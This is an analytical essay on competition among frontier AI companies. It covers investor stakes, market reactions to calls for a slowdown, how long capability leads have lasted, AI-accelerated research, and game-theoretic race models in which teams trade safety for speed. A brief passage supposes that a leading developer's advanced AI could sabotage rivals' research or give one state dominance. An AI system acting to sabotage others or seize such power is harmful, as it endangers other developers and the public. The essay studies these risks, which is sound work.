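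But a stake without votes can still affect the company that holds it. Google gets 13.4 cents of every dollar of value that Anthropic's shareholders gain, so taking business from Anthropic lowers the value of Google's own stake. In the table's example, with an accident that destroys the whole market, a λ of 0.134 would lower the risk Google accepts from 50.5 percent to about 44 percent. Google needs no influence over Anthropic for this, but its management has to count the stake when deciding how fast to move.

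To coordinate rivals, investors also need information about them, which companies try to limit. Venture funds see sensitive documents, which is one reason a startup may object when its backer funds a competitor. Sam Altman has said under oath that OpenAI told investors they would lose access to its confidential information if they made non-passive investments in its competitors. American antitrust law generally bars the same person from sitting on the boards of two competing companies. Some minority investors do get board representation, as Spark Capital did at Anthropic after leading its $450 million round in 2023.

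Contracts can give investors influence that their shares do not, though not necessarily in favour of caution. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, which Anthropic blacked out in the published agreement. Funding tied to revenue gives a company a reason to release its next model sooner. Zinner cautions that such rights don't show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

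### Reactions to the calls for a slowdown

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic suggested a coordinated worldwide slowdown in AI development, as Pigman (2026) reports in *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development*. It had filed confidentially to go public only days earlier, and its shares did not yet trade, so there was no share price to show investors' reaction. Amir (2026), in *Semiconductor stocks just had their worst week since 2020*, described a steep fall in chip stocks on 13 June, but the market was also reacting to other bad news. Traders usually respond to a public statement within a day or two, so Anthropic's suggestion was probably not the main cause.

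The September call gives a cleaner test. Dario Amodei made it on Saturday 12 September, Altman and others backed him, and markets opened on Monday. Nvidia closed down 3.36 percent, AMD 4.4 percent and the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML 7.25 percent, while the Nasdaq index lost only 0.56 percent, according to the Chinese business outlet 第一财经 (Yicai), in *“AI减速论”砸向芯片股，英伟达市值一夜蒸发超1700亿美元* (2026). On Monday morning Alphabet was up almost 2 percent, Microsoft 1.6 percent and Meta about 1.4 percent (Roytburg, *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*, 2026). Amazon was down about 1.6 percent.

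Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, explained the split to Roytburg. If progress slows, the big cloud companies can stop building data centres and collect the returns on those they have, while Nvidia loses its orders. If he is right, traders liked the prospect of Alphabet spending less, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they valued it mainly for its chance of taking the whole market. Another analyst, Dan Ives, suggested that Meta and other developers could use a slowdown at OpenAI and Anthropic to catch up. A believer in winner-take-all would buy Meta for that reason, so its rise fits either view.

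The size of the fall is just as ambiguous. A share price should fall by the increase in the chance of a slowdown times the fraction of the company's value the slowdown would wipe out. Nvidia's 3.36 percent fall could reflect a 5-point increase in the chance of a slowdown that would cost it two-thirds of its value, or a 34-point increase in the chance of one that would cost it a tenth. Luria himself doubted that the slowdown was real, since no company had announced a halt to training.

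Other things were also moving prices. Oil had passed $108 a barrel, the yield on ten-year government bonds had touched 5 percent, and traders expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates. Nvidia had already lost about 5 percent in the four trading days before the call, while other AI researchers were issuing their own warnings. The next morning AMD rose 3.48 percent, according to International Business Times' *AMD Shares Rebound 3.48% as Chip Stocks Recover* (2026), and regained about three-quarters of Monday's loss.

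Share prices also can't reveal how likely investors think a catastrophe is. Someone who sells Nvidia shares because AI may kill everyone can't use the money if it does. Prices respond to dangers that investors would survive and could profit from predicting, such as new regulation or a fall in orders.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, responded to the September call with the advice to "run as fast as you can", which Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026) quotes from the Guardian. Two months later, Nvidia still invested in Anthropic. Nvidia sells chips to nearly everyone in the race, so it gains from speed even if no one wins.

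### Anthropic's listing

Investors bought Anthropic's shares despite its calls for restraint and its long list of dangers. The offering and the private sale together came to nearly $120 billion, including the underwriters' extra shares. The stock closed 17 percent above its offer price on the first day, The Information's *Why Anthropic’s VC Investors Aren’t Letting Go* reports, and then fell to $88.91 on the second, 7 percent above that price. A first-day jump of that size is about average for American listings over the past few decades, so it is weak evidence of anything specific to AI.

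The buyers may have thought that Anthropic would never slow down alone, or that a slowdown binding every company would do it little harm, or they may simply have wanted a share of its growing revenue. At least four venture firms were in line to make ten times their money or more while OpenAI, Google and xAI were all still competing, so a venture fund can get the very large success it depends on without any company winning the race.

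Anthropic's shares now trade every day, so its product announcements provide another test of what investors believe. A breakthrough at Anthropic should push Alphabet's shares down if investors expect a single winner, but it could lift both companies' shares if they expect a growing market with room for several. Google's stake in Anthropic makes the result harder to interpret. Alphabet gains about $13 billion whenever Anthropic's value rises by $100 billion, so its shares could rise even if investors thought Gemini had become less competitive.

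## How long leads in AI have lasted

OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, remained the most capable language model for about a year, according to the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmark results into one score. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top model has changed 17 times since early 2024 and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

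Seven weeks understates how long a company can lead, because the count is by model and includes the times a company overtook itself. In Epoch AI's scores from June 2026, OpenAI had the best widely released model from 11 December 2025 until at least 9 June 2026. Rivals kept matching its models during those six months, but by then it had usually released a better one. The same scores give the time each leading model had before another company matched it:

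| Leading model | Released | First rival to match it | Days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 103 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | November 2025 | GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 56 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 84 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | April 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 47 |

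Many of these differences are smaller than the index's margin of error. Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0 and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3, but each score is uncertain by several points. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro never led in Epoch AI's June scores, although it led for two weeks in February and March 2026 in the scores from a few weeks earlier.

People who compare answers side by side see even less difference. Stanford's AI institute (Stanford HAI, 2026) reports ratings from the Arena leaderboard, where users vote for the better of two answers. In March 2026 Anthropic had 1,503 points, xAI 1,495, Google 1,494 and OpenAI 1,481. Under the usual formula for such ratings, Anthropic's 22-point lead over OpenAI means voters prefer its answer about 53 percent of the time. The ranking also depends on the measure. xAI came second in the Arena, but the Grok model it released in April, eight months after GPT-5,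 scored below GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index.

### Open-weight models

Developers of open-weight models publish the parameters for anyone to download and run. Most have far less computing power than the frontier companies, so their progress is a harder test of whether followers can keep up. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap between open and closed models on another index, the Artificial Analysis Progress Index. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. The best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, had 337, a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier.

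The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights in November, and it grew by a day every day after that because no better open model appeared. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 175 days behind when it came out on 1 December. These lags vary without a clear trend.

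Other measurements give longer lags. Epoch AI estimated an average lag of four months for early 2026, which *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes as slightly wider than in October 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag in cyberattack skill at six to seven months in October 2026. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. The private tests are probably the better guide, because developers can't train a model, deliberately or by accident, for questions they have never seen.

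All these figures measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes this from how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. The two measures differ when the leader and follower improve at different speeds. Epoch AI's four-month lag corresponds to about 8 points on its index. The frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and a follower improving at that pace would need almost seven months to gain 8 points.

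These comparisons also cover only publicly available models. A company may have reached the same score months earlier with a model it had not released.

### Revenue

The lead in revenue has changed hands more slowly. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, put the company's annualised revenue at $2 billion for 2023, $6 billion for 2024 and more than $20 billion for 2025. In the February 2026 interview with Patel, Amodei put Anthropic's at about $100 million, $1 billion and $9 to $10 billion for the same years. OpenAI's revenue was about 20 times Anthropic's in 2023 and about twice Anthropic's in 2025.

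Anthropic then overtook OpenAI. *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* (Pejic, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $17 billion for Anthropic and $10 billion for OpenAI. Anthropic also had 55 percent of what businesses spent on direct access to language models, close to double OpenAI's share, while ChatGPT still dominated among consumers. Even in second place, OpenAI was growing by roughly 50 percent a quarter, about as fast as Anthropic.

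Pejic nevertheless thinks OpenAI may drop out, leaving Anthropic and Google. The argument is that frontier models need enormous investment, which Anthropic can now raise by selling shares to the public, while OpenAI's heavy losses would make its own listing difficult. If this is right, a company could fall behind permanently while its models were still nearly as good as the leader's. But the same reasoning in 2023 would have favoured OpenAI, which had 20 times Anthropic's revenue and far more capital.

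### Scoring the 2023 forecast

In its 2023 pitch, Anthropic predicted that the leaders of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead to catch. So far no outsider has taken the lead. It has moved among OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which is consistent with the forecast. xAI roughly matched OpenAI's o3 in July 2025 but then fell behind.

The forecast's claim that the leaders would be too far ahead to catch looks weaker. Meta's Muse Spark scored 154.6 on Epoch AI's index in April 2026, about four months after OpenAI had passed that level. Moonshot is three months behind on Raschka's measure. Neither company has caught up, but neither is losing ground quickly, and a leader could lose a three-month advantage through one serious mistake. The forecast correctly anticipated a small leading group, but there has been almost no time to test its claim about later years.

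Computing power may explain the small group better than any special advantage from having good models early. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). A new company with comparable funds might still enter, as xAI did between 2023 and 2025.

### When AI does the research

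People did most of the research behind this record. If AI takes over that work, which it has begun to do, the next few years may look very different. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that the share of working days on which contributors to OpenAI's coding tool Codex merged very-high-effort code rose from about 2 percent to 8 percent in a year.

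METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent eleven weeks examining AI's effect on Anthropic's progress. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. That estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR tentatively attributed 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI and found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

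Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it had removed confidential details that might help competitors move faster. It evidently thinks rivals could use what it knows to catch up.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, changed its predictions mainly because of METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI has sped up progress to 1.7 times what it would otherwise be. They consider this a much bigger change than making each employee 1.7 times as productive. Unless companies deliberately slow down, they all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, meaning AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers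 working without AI. They put the chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent.

Three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model had given less than a 4 percent chance of such a speed-up by November. A surprise this large could mean that progress is much faster than the group thought, or that METR's uncertain estimate is too high. The group's methods also give different dates, from February 2027 to the middle of 2028. These are forecasts of speed, and if every company accelerates equally, the leader gains no extra time over its rivals.

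#### How a small lead could grow

Amadori and colleagues argued that leads last because self-improving AI can only widen the gap between the leader and the rest. Whether the gap widens depends on how one measures it and on what sets each company's speed.

Suppose capability comes in levels and each level doubles the speed of research. Company A needs 12 months to get from level 1 to level 2, then 6, 3 and 1.5 months for the next three steps. Company B starts from level 1 three months after A. The table shows the month in which each company reaches each level, first if B matches A's speed at each level, then if B works at half that speed from level 2 onward.

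| Level | A | B, as fast as A was | B, half as fast from level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 15 | 15 |
| 3 | 18 | 21 | 27 |
| 4 | 21 | 24 | 33 |
| 5 | 22.5 | 25.5 | 36 |

If B is as fast as A was at the same level, it stays three months behind, but the difference in capability on a given day grows. B is half a level behind when A reaches level 3, and one and a half levels behind when A reaches level 5. The same holds for any pattern of acceleration, provided each company's speed depends only on its own capability, because B then repeats A's history three months late.

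Self-improvement alone therefore doesn't make a lead impossible to close. A must also have some lasting advantage, or use its three-month lead to stop B. If B moves at half of A's speed, perhaps because it has fewer chips on which to run AI researchers, it falls 13.5 months behind by level 5. Or A, once at level 5, might be able to sabotage B's research or take so many of B's customers that B runs out of money.

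The example also assumes that progress doesn't get harder. If each level took twice as much research as the one before, the extra work would cancel the gain in speed. Every level would take 12 months, and B would stay a quarter of a level behind.

### Imitation and computing power

Followers don't have to repeat all of the leader's work. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, and several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. Followers can also use distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI weakly suggests that distillation could let a follower get close to the frontier's broad abilities with several times less computing, but doubts that it makes up for a tenfold disadvantage.

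Copying can only partly help followers catch up. A follower that learned every secret of a new model on its release day would still need perhaps three months to train its own. Frontier companies also copy from smaller ones, particularly those that publish their work. Distillation requires access to the model being copied, so a company that uses its best model for research could keep it private and leave followers only older ones to learn from. Imitation may have kept past gaps small because companies sold access to their best models, and they would have less reason to do so if using the models internally were worth more than selling access.

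Lifland and colleagues expect that if the leader developed a superhuman AI researcher in the near future, China could probably steal the recipe for training it, and maybe the model itself.

Computing power limits how fast the leader can advance, since even excellent AI researchers must wait for chips to run their experiments, but it limits followers more. Epoch AI points out that companies with the most computing can run more of the best AI on their own research, so the gap in capability could widen even if the gap in computing stays the same. That matches the last column of the table. The case for a growing lag is weaker among OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which all have enormous computing budgets.

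### Customers and governments

Customers switch suppliers slowly, which makes a short lead hard to turn into market share. If a tenth of business customers reconsider their supplier each quarter, a company that is ahead for three months can win at most a tenth of the market before its rival catches up. Habit probably helps explain why OpenAI still dominates among consumers after losing the lead in revenue. Slow switching protects rivals less from a company that doesn't need customers because it uses its AI to do more research or to gain military power for a state.

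A government could also take control of a leading company, force it to share its technology or forbid it to release a model. Other interventions help the leader. American export controls on chips make it harder for Chinese developers to catch up, although some get computing power through smuggling or foreign cloud services. Epoch AI thinks the gap between the two countries is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, but is less sure about the longer run. States that fear domination have strong reasons to spend whatever catching up costs, as the Soviet Union did when it ended the American nuclear monopoly after four years.

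### Economic studies of concentration

Economists who expect the AI market to become concentrated mostly don't assume that one company's models will stay better. Korinek and Vipra emphasise the rising cost of training. *Old Moats for New Models* (2024), by Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Krieger and Abhishek Nagaraj, considers whether a company can keep others from using its ideas and whether it controls what a rival needs to enter the market, such as computing infrastructure and access to customers. The paper argues that tight control of these complementary assets will probably produce a concentrated market. By this reasoning, Google could prosper with the second-best model because it owns chips, data centres and a search engine.

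*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (2025), by Mert Demirer, Andrey Fradkin and colleagues, examines what customers bought, using data from Microsoft's cloud and from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. The leading models and developers changed often, no model dominated every use, and customers kept buying older and less capable ones. This is direct evidence against a winner-take-all market, but OpenRouter makes switching unusually easy, and Epoch AI cautions that most Claude users probably don't reach it through OpenRouter.

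### Which claims the record can test

These data are most relevant to the claim that one company will own the market because its model is slightly better. GPT-4's year in the lead gave OpenAI a good opportunity to do that, but two rivals caught up in capability and one overtook OpenAI in revenue. The evidence fits a winner-take-most market with a few very large companies. It doesn't show whether the cost of training will eventually reduce them to one or two.

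The claim about runaway leads concerns conditions that are only beginning to exist. METR's estimate is evidence that AI can speed up a company's research, but not that the company is increasing its lead over rivals. A better test would track the lag in months between companies with similar computing power, including their unreleased models. If AI took over most of the research and the lag stayed at two or three months, that would count against the claim. If the lag grew with each new model, rivals' success in catching up before would be a poor guide to whether they could do so again.

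Benchmarks and revenue can't be used to test the claim that a lead in AI could let one state dominate another. At the average pace since late 2024, a three-month lead equals about 3.5 points on Epoch AI's index, and at twice that pace it equals about 7. Nobody knows how many points ahead one state would need to be to overpower another, or whether the weaker side could respond in time.

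## Models in which each company chooses its safety once

When companies are only two or three months apart, a follower can take the lead by skipping tests. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this temptation, and much of the later work on AI races starts from it.

In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which reflects its talent, money and other resources. It chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is

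*c* − *s*,

and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. With probability 1 − *s*, the AI causes a disaster.

A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, and 0 after a disaster, whoever caused it. The loss from losing, *e*, is the prize spread as a share of the prize. Armstrong and colleagues call it enmity. At *e* = 1 the winner takes all, and at *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins. At *e* = 0.4 a rival's safe win is 40 percent as bad as a disaster (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021, *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*).

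The right value of *e* depends on whose losses it measures. A shareholder's stake might be worthless after either a defeat or a disaster, which would make *e* close to 1. An employee who would survive the company's bankruptcy but not the disaster should have a much lower *e*.

### The limit on the leader's safety

Suppose everyone knows how capable each team is, and the leader is ahead of its nearest follower by Δ (delta). If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win by choosing a level just below *s* − Δ. Undercutting is therefore worth about *s* − Δ to the follower. If it stays behind, it gets 1 − *e* with probability *s*. It undercuts when

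*s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*,

which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*. A leader that wants to stay ahead can't keep its safety above Δ/*e*. The table shows this limit for a lead of 0.2.

| Loss from losing (*e*) | Highest safety the leader can keep | Chance of disaster at that level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.7 | 0.29 | 71% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% |

At *e* = 0.4, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5 and the follower chooses 0.3. The follower would get 0.3 whether it undercut the leader or stayed behind (0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3), so it has no reason to change its choice. The leader would lose the race if it chose more safety.

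Outcomes below the limit can be stable too. If the follower had cut its safety to 0.1, the leader would have to choose 0.3 to stay ahead, and neither could gain by changing only its own choice. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the model, so that the team with the best score is the most likely to win but not certain to. This version has a single equilibrium, which approaches Δ/*e* as luck disappears.

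The limit depends on how much the follower believes it would lose. A leader may know that second place is valuable and still have to take large risks because its follower believes it isn't. If only the leader exaggerates the value of winning, the limit does not change.

A small lead also lowers the limit. With a lead of 0.05, the leader can keep a safety level of only 0.125 even at *e* = 0.4. If frontier companies are nearly tied, as their benchmark scores suggest, moderate beliefs about the prize can produce a dangerous race.

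### What the teams know and how many there are

Teams may not know how capable they or their rivals are. Armstrong and colleagues assume that each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and µ. Capability mostly decides the race when µ is large, but a team can make up for low capability by cutting precautions when µ is small.

If no team knows any capability, including its own, then each of *n* teams chooses

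*s* = µ/(*en*),

or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. A small cut in safety, ε, raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth *es*. The cut does harm only if the team would have won anyway, which has probability 1/*n*. The gain and the loss balance when *es*/µ = 1/*n*.

If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses *s* = *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to a maximum of 1, so weaker teams take more risk. The next table shows the chance of disaster at µ = 1, calculated from the paper's formulas.

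| What teams know | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.4 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 0% | 80% | 50% |
| Their own capability | 67% | 52% | 83% | 68% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 35% | 83% | 60% |

Ignorance is safest because a team that doesn't know its position can't tell when cutting safety would win the race. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were nearly this ignorant, since they knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Frontier companies can now test each other's released models, so they know much more about their relative positions, though they know less about the models their rivals keep private.

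Once teams know their own capability, learning about their rivals can raise or lower the risk. It lowers the risk in the table at *e* = 0.4, but with two teams, *e* = 1 and µ = 2, it raises the chance of disaster from 33 to 42 percent. Emery-Xu and colleagues explain that teams compete less when they discover they are far apart and cut safety sharply when they discover they are close. They find that public information is more dangerous than private information only when a small lead is very likely to decide the race. Publishing more about each company's progress could therefore make the race safer or more dangerous, depending on how much luck the race involves.

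More teams usually mean more danger, but adding teams can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability. At *e* = 0.5 and µ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3 percent to 1.3 percent, because only weak teams take risks under these conditions and the best of five teams is seldom weak.

These results assume that only the winner's safety matters. A company that comes second may also release a dangerous AI system, and Emery-Xu and colleagues extend their model to allow for this. If the winner and the loser contribute equally to overall safety and neither knows its capability, each team chooses half as much safety at *e* = 1, and four-fifths as much at *e* = 0.4, as it would if only the winner's safety counted (as long as neither assumption leads to complete safety). Each team chooses less because its precautions slow only itself, while its rival shares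 the benefit.

### What safety costs

All of these results also depend on the assumption that safety costs speed. Subtracting *s* from the score means that every extra unit of safety slows a team by the same amount. If a unit of safety costs only *k* units of speed, the score becomes *c* − *ks* and the limit on the leader's safety becomes

Δ/(*ke*).

With a lead of 0.2 and *k* = 0.5, the leader can keep a safety level of 0.4 at *e* = 1 and complete safety at *e* = 0.4. Halving how much safety slows a company has the same effect on the limit as halving what the follower would lose. If safety doesn't slow companies, nobody has a reason to cut it.

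The assumption fits tests for rare catastrophes, which mostly delay a release, better than it fits the safety work that Trout expects to win customers. Faster tests would lower *k* without changing anyone's belief about the prize. Armstrong and colleagues similarly suggest directing research toward kinds of AI where taking risks gains a team little speed.

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two companies that each choose between releasing an AI system now and testing it first. The company that releases early gets a larger market share, but if the two technologies are similar, its rival learns about the danger from the release, so waiting can be an advantage. Competition can therefore make companies release too early, or it can make each wait for the other to take the risk. As the technology becomes more likely to be unsafe, the main problem shifts from too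 much early release to too little, measured by the companies' joint profit. At still higher risk, neither company releases early, with or without competition.

The same first-mover advantage can lead to either of two equilibria, one in which both companies release early and one in which both wait. In the first, each company hurries only because it expects the other to hurry, which Choi and colleagues call a race driven by fear of missing out.

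### More companies sharing the same resources

In the Armstrong model, an extra team brings its own capability. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead models companies that divide a fixed pool of resources. Each company splits its share between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which makes catastrophe less likely but delays AGI. With more companies, more of the pool goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and catastrophe is more likely.

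The 1/*n* in the Armstrong model suggests that this is because a company suffers from its own carelessness only if it wins, and a company with many rivals is unlikely to win.

This result depends on the fixed pool. Elon Musk's xAI raised billions of dollars, so its entry added to the industry's resources as well as dividing them. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving every company more resources always brings AGI closer, but its effect on the risk depends on the size of the market. With few companies, extra resources can make catastrophe less likely because companies spend some of them on safety, but above a critical market size they make it more likely. Heavy investment by people who expect a single winner could therefore improve safety in a concentrated industry and reduce it in a fragmented one, while leaving less time to prepare in both.

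#### Racing for something with negative value

Above the same critical size, companies race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Wioletta Dziuda explains in an article from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it raced, so it may as well try to win.

An invented example shows how this works. AGI is worth 100 to the winner and nothing to anyone else, a catastrophe costs every company 200, and its probability is 40 percent whoever wins. Reaching AGI first is worth

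0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 = −20.

Every company would prefer that nobody built the AI, an outcome worth 0. But if a rival builds it, a company that has dropped out gets −0.4 × 200 = −80. A company that races has a chance of getting −20 instead.

The difference between winning and losing is 60, which is the chance of avoiding catastrophe times the gap between the winner's and loser's prizes. The loss from a catastrophe cancels out because the company bears it whether it wins or loses. If the winner got 60 and the loser 40, the difference would be only 12. The company would still want to win, but it would give up much less to do so.

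This argument assumes that a rival will build AGI anyway and will be equally careful. If dropping out made catastrophe less likely, a company might do better to leave the race. If the company thought its rival would create a 50 percent risk of catastrophe instead of 40 percent, losing would leave it 100 worse off. It would then have more reason to race, even if it cared little about the prize. A company's confidence that it is safer than its rivals can therefore have the same effect as a belief that the winner takes all.

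Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues think their model helps explain why some AI leaders warn of catastrophe and ask for regulation while investing billions in development. Rules that bind everyone would remove the pressure to keep up. They also find that one company can improve the outcome for all by credibly committing to move more slowly, because its rivals should then slow down too.

### When companies copy whoever succeeds

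In *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), companies imitate each other instead of calculating their best choice as they do in the preceding models. A population of companies, 100 in the main examples, competes in pairs. Each race has many steps. Safe companies pay for precautions at every step, while unsafe companies skip them and move *v* times as fast. The first to finish gets the prize, and companies that finish together share it. An unsafe company has probability *p* of losing everything it has earned.

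Some players always act safely, some always act unsafely, and others begin safely and then copy what their opponent did at the previous step. From time to time, players compare their earnings and tend to adopt the behaviour of those who earn more.

Suppose the prize is so large that earnings along the way hardly matter, and that it is worth 100 per step to a winner moving at safe speed. An unsafe player with *v* = 1.5 finishes in two-thirds the time, which makes the prize worth 150 per step. If *p* is 60 percent, the player keeps 40 percent of that on average, or 60 per step.

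| A player's earnings per step | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 50 | 0 |
| Unsafe | 60 | 30 |

Unsafe play earns more against either rival, although two safe players earn more than two unsafe ones. This is another prisoner's dilemma. More generally, two safe players do better than two unsafe ones when

*p* > 1 − 1/*v*,

which is 33 percent here. But safe play tends to spread only when

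*p* > 1 − 1/(3*v*),

or 78 percent. The second condition comes from comparing what safe and unsafe players earn against an even mix of both types. Between 33 and 78 percent, unsafe play takes over although all the players would earn more if everyone were safe. Below 33 percent, the players themselves are better off taking the risk.

Unsafe play can prevail even when everyone being safe is a Nash equilibrium. At *p* = 0.7, a player facing a safe rival earns 50 by being safe and 45 by being unsafe, so nobody has a reason to switch if everyone is safe. But a safe player who meets an unsafe one still gets nothing, which makes unsafe behaviour more likely to spread in the long run. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) calculates the equilibria for a version of the game in which a beaten safe player still earns a little. In that version, everyone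 being safe is an equilibrium once the maximum risk of a setback reaches 51.5 percent, and everyone being unsafe remains an equilibrium up to 92.1 percent.

When each race has more than two players, unsafe play wrongly takes over across a wider range, because a single unsafe player is enough to beat all the safe ones. Han and colleagues find that there is then no range in which safety spreads by itself.

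The size of the prize relative to ordinary earnings strongly affects whether players choose safety. Han and colleagues use a prize of 10,000 and earnings of 4 per step. In a race of 100 steps, the prize is worth 100 per step, and unsafe play dominates at *p* = 0.6. In a race of a million steps, it is worth only 0.01 per step, and safe play dominates. In such long races, players can choose safety when everyone would earn more by taking risks. This can happen when the risk is low and others are fairly likely to detect unsafe work.

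Han and colleagues measure welfare by the players' average earnings, so "everyone" means the competitors, and the model leaves out harm to people who aren't in the race. Counting that harm would justify safety at lower values of *p*.

The spread of unsafe play also depends on who competes with whom. In the basic model, every player can meet every other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) puts the players on networks instead. When all players have the same number of neighbours, the results barely change. When a few have many more connections than the rest, unsafe play becomes much less common. That reduction probably doesn't apply to the frontier, where OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all compete directly with each other. With only three companies, one could also change the outcome by deciding to behave differently, regardless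 of what had succeeded before.

### If companies overestimate the prize

In the Armstrong model, every team knows what it would lose by coming second. Suppose instead that the true loss is 0.4 but the follower believes it is 1. With a lead of 0.2, the leader must lower its safety from 0.5 to 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 80 percent. At the true loss, the leader's expected payoff falls from 0.5 to 0.2 and the follower's from 0.3 to 0.12. Both are worse off even if the leader knows the true loss. If the follower believed the loss was only 0.2, the leader could choose complete safety.

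A mistaken belief can also make restraint impossible where it would otherwise be stable. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that either race toward superintelligence or pause to make it as safe as possible. A state that pauses can still win, but its chances are lower if the other races. If a racing state wins, there is a 15 percent chance of catastrophe. The winner's advantage *W* plays the same role as *e*. The harm from a catastrophe, *C*, is measured against the value of a safe win, so *C* = 1 means that a catastrophe is as bad as a safe win is good. Unlike the model of Armstrong and colleagues, this one allows a catastrophe to be much worse than losing to a rival.

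Their formulas give the following thresholds for two equally capable rivals when luck plays a small part:

| Winner's advantage (*W*) | A state pauses if its rival pauses when *C* is above | It pauses even if its rival races when *C* is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| 0.7 | 0.81 | 5.91 |
| 0.4 | 0.04 | 2.95 |

If *C* is 1 and the winner's advantage is actually 0.4, each state prefers to pause as long as the other does. But if both overestimate the advantage as 1, each prefers to race even if the other pauses, so trust alone can no longer prevent a race. The algebra would be the same for two companies, though their *C* might be lower if they counted only the damage to their own business.

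Restraint is easier when luck plays a larger part in who wins. Doubling Roussel and colleagues' measure of technological uncertainty lowers the first threshold at *W* = 1 from 1.59 to 0.76, because racing then improves a state's chances less. Someone who overestimates how reliably a small lead produces victory will therefore race in situations where a better-informed person would pause, even if both agree about the prize.

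In Han and colleagues' model, players copy success they can observe, so beliefs about the prize matter less directly. But AI companies can succeed at raising money long before anyone wins the race. If investors overestimate the prize and give more capital to the fastest company, its rivals may copy its behaviour even if the company never earns the profits investors expected.

In the models of Armstrong and Roussel, companies or states choose once and cannot learn that they were wrong. Fudenberg and Koh point out that a static race model also leaves out whether competitors can observe each other and coordinate over time. A real company can see a rival slow down, or see that the runner-up is still making money, and change its mind before its next release.

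## Models of a race that unfolds over time

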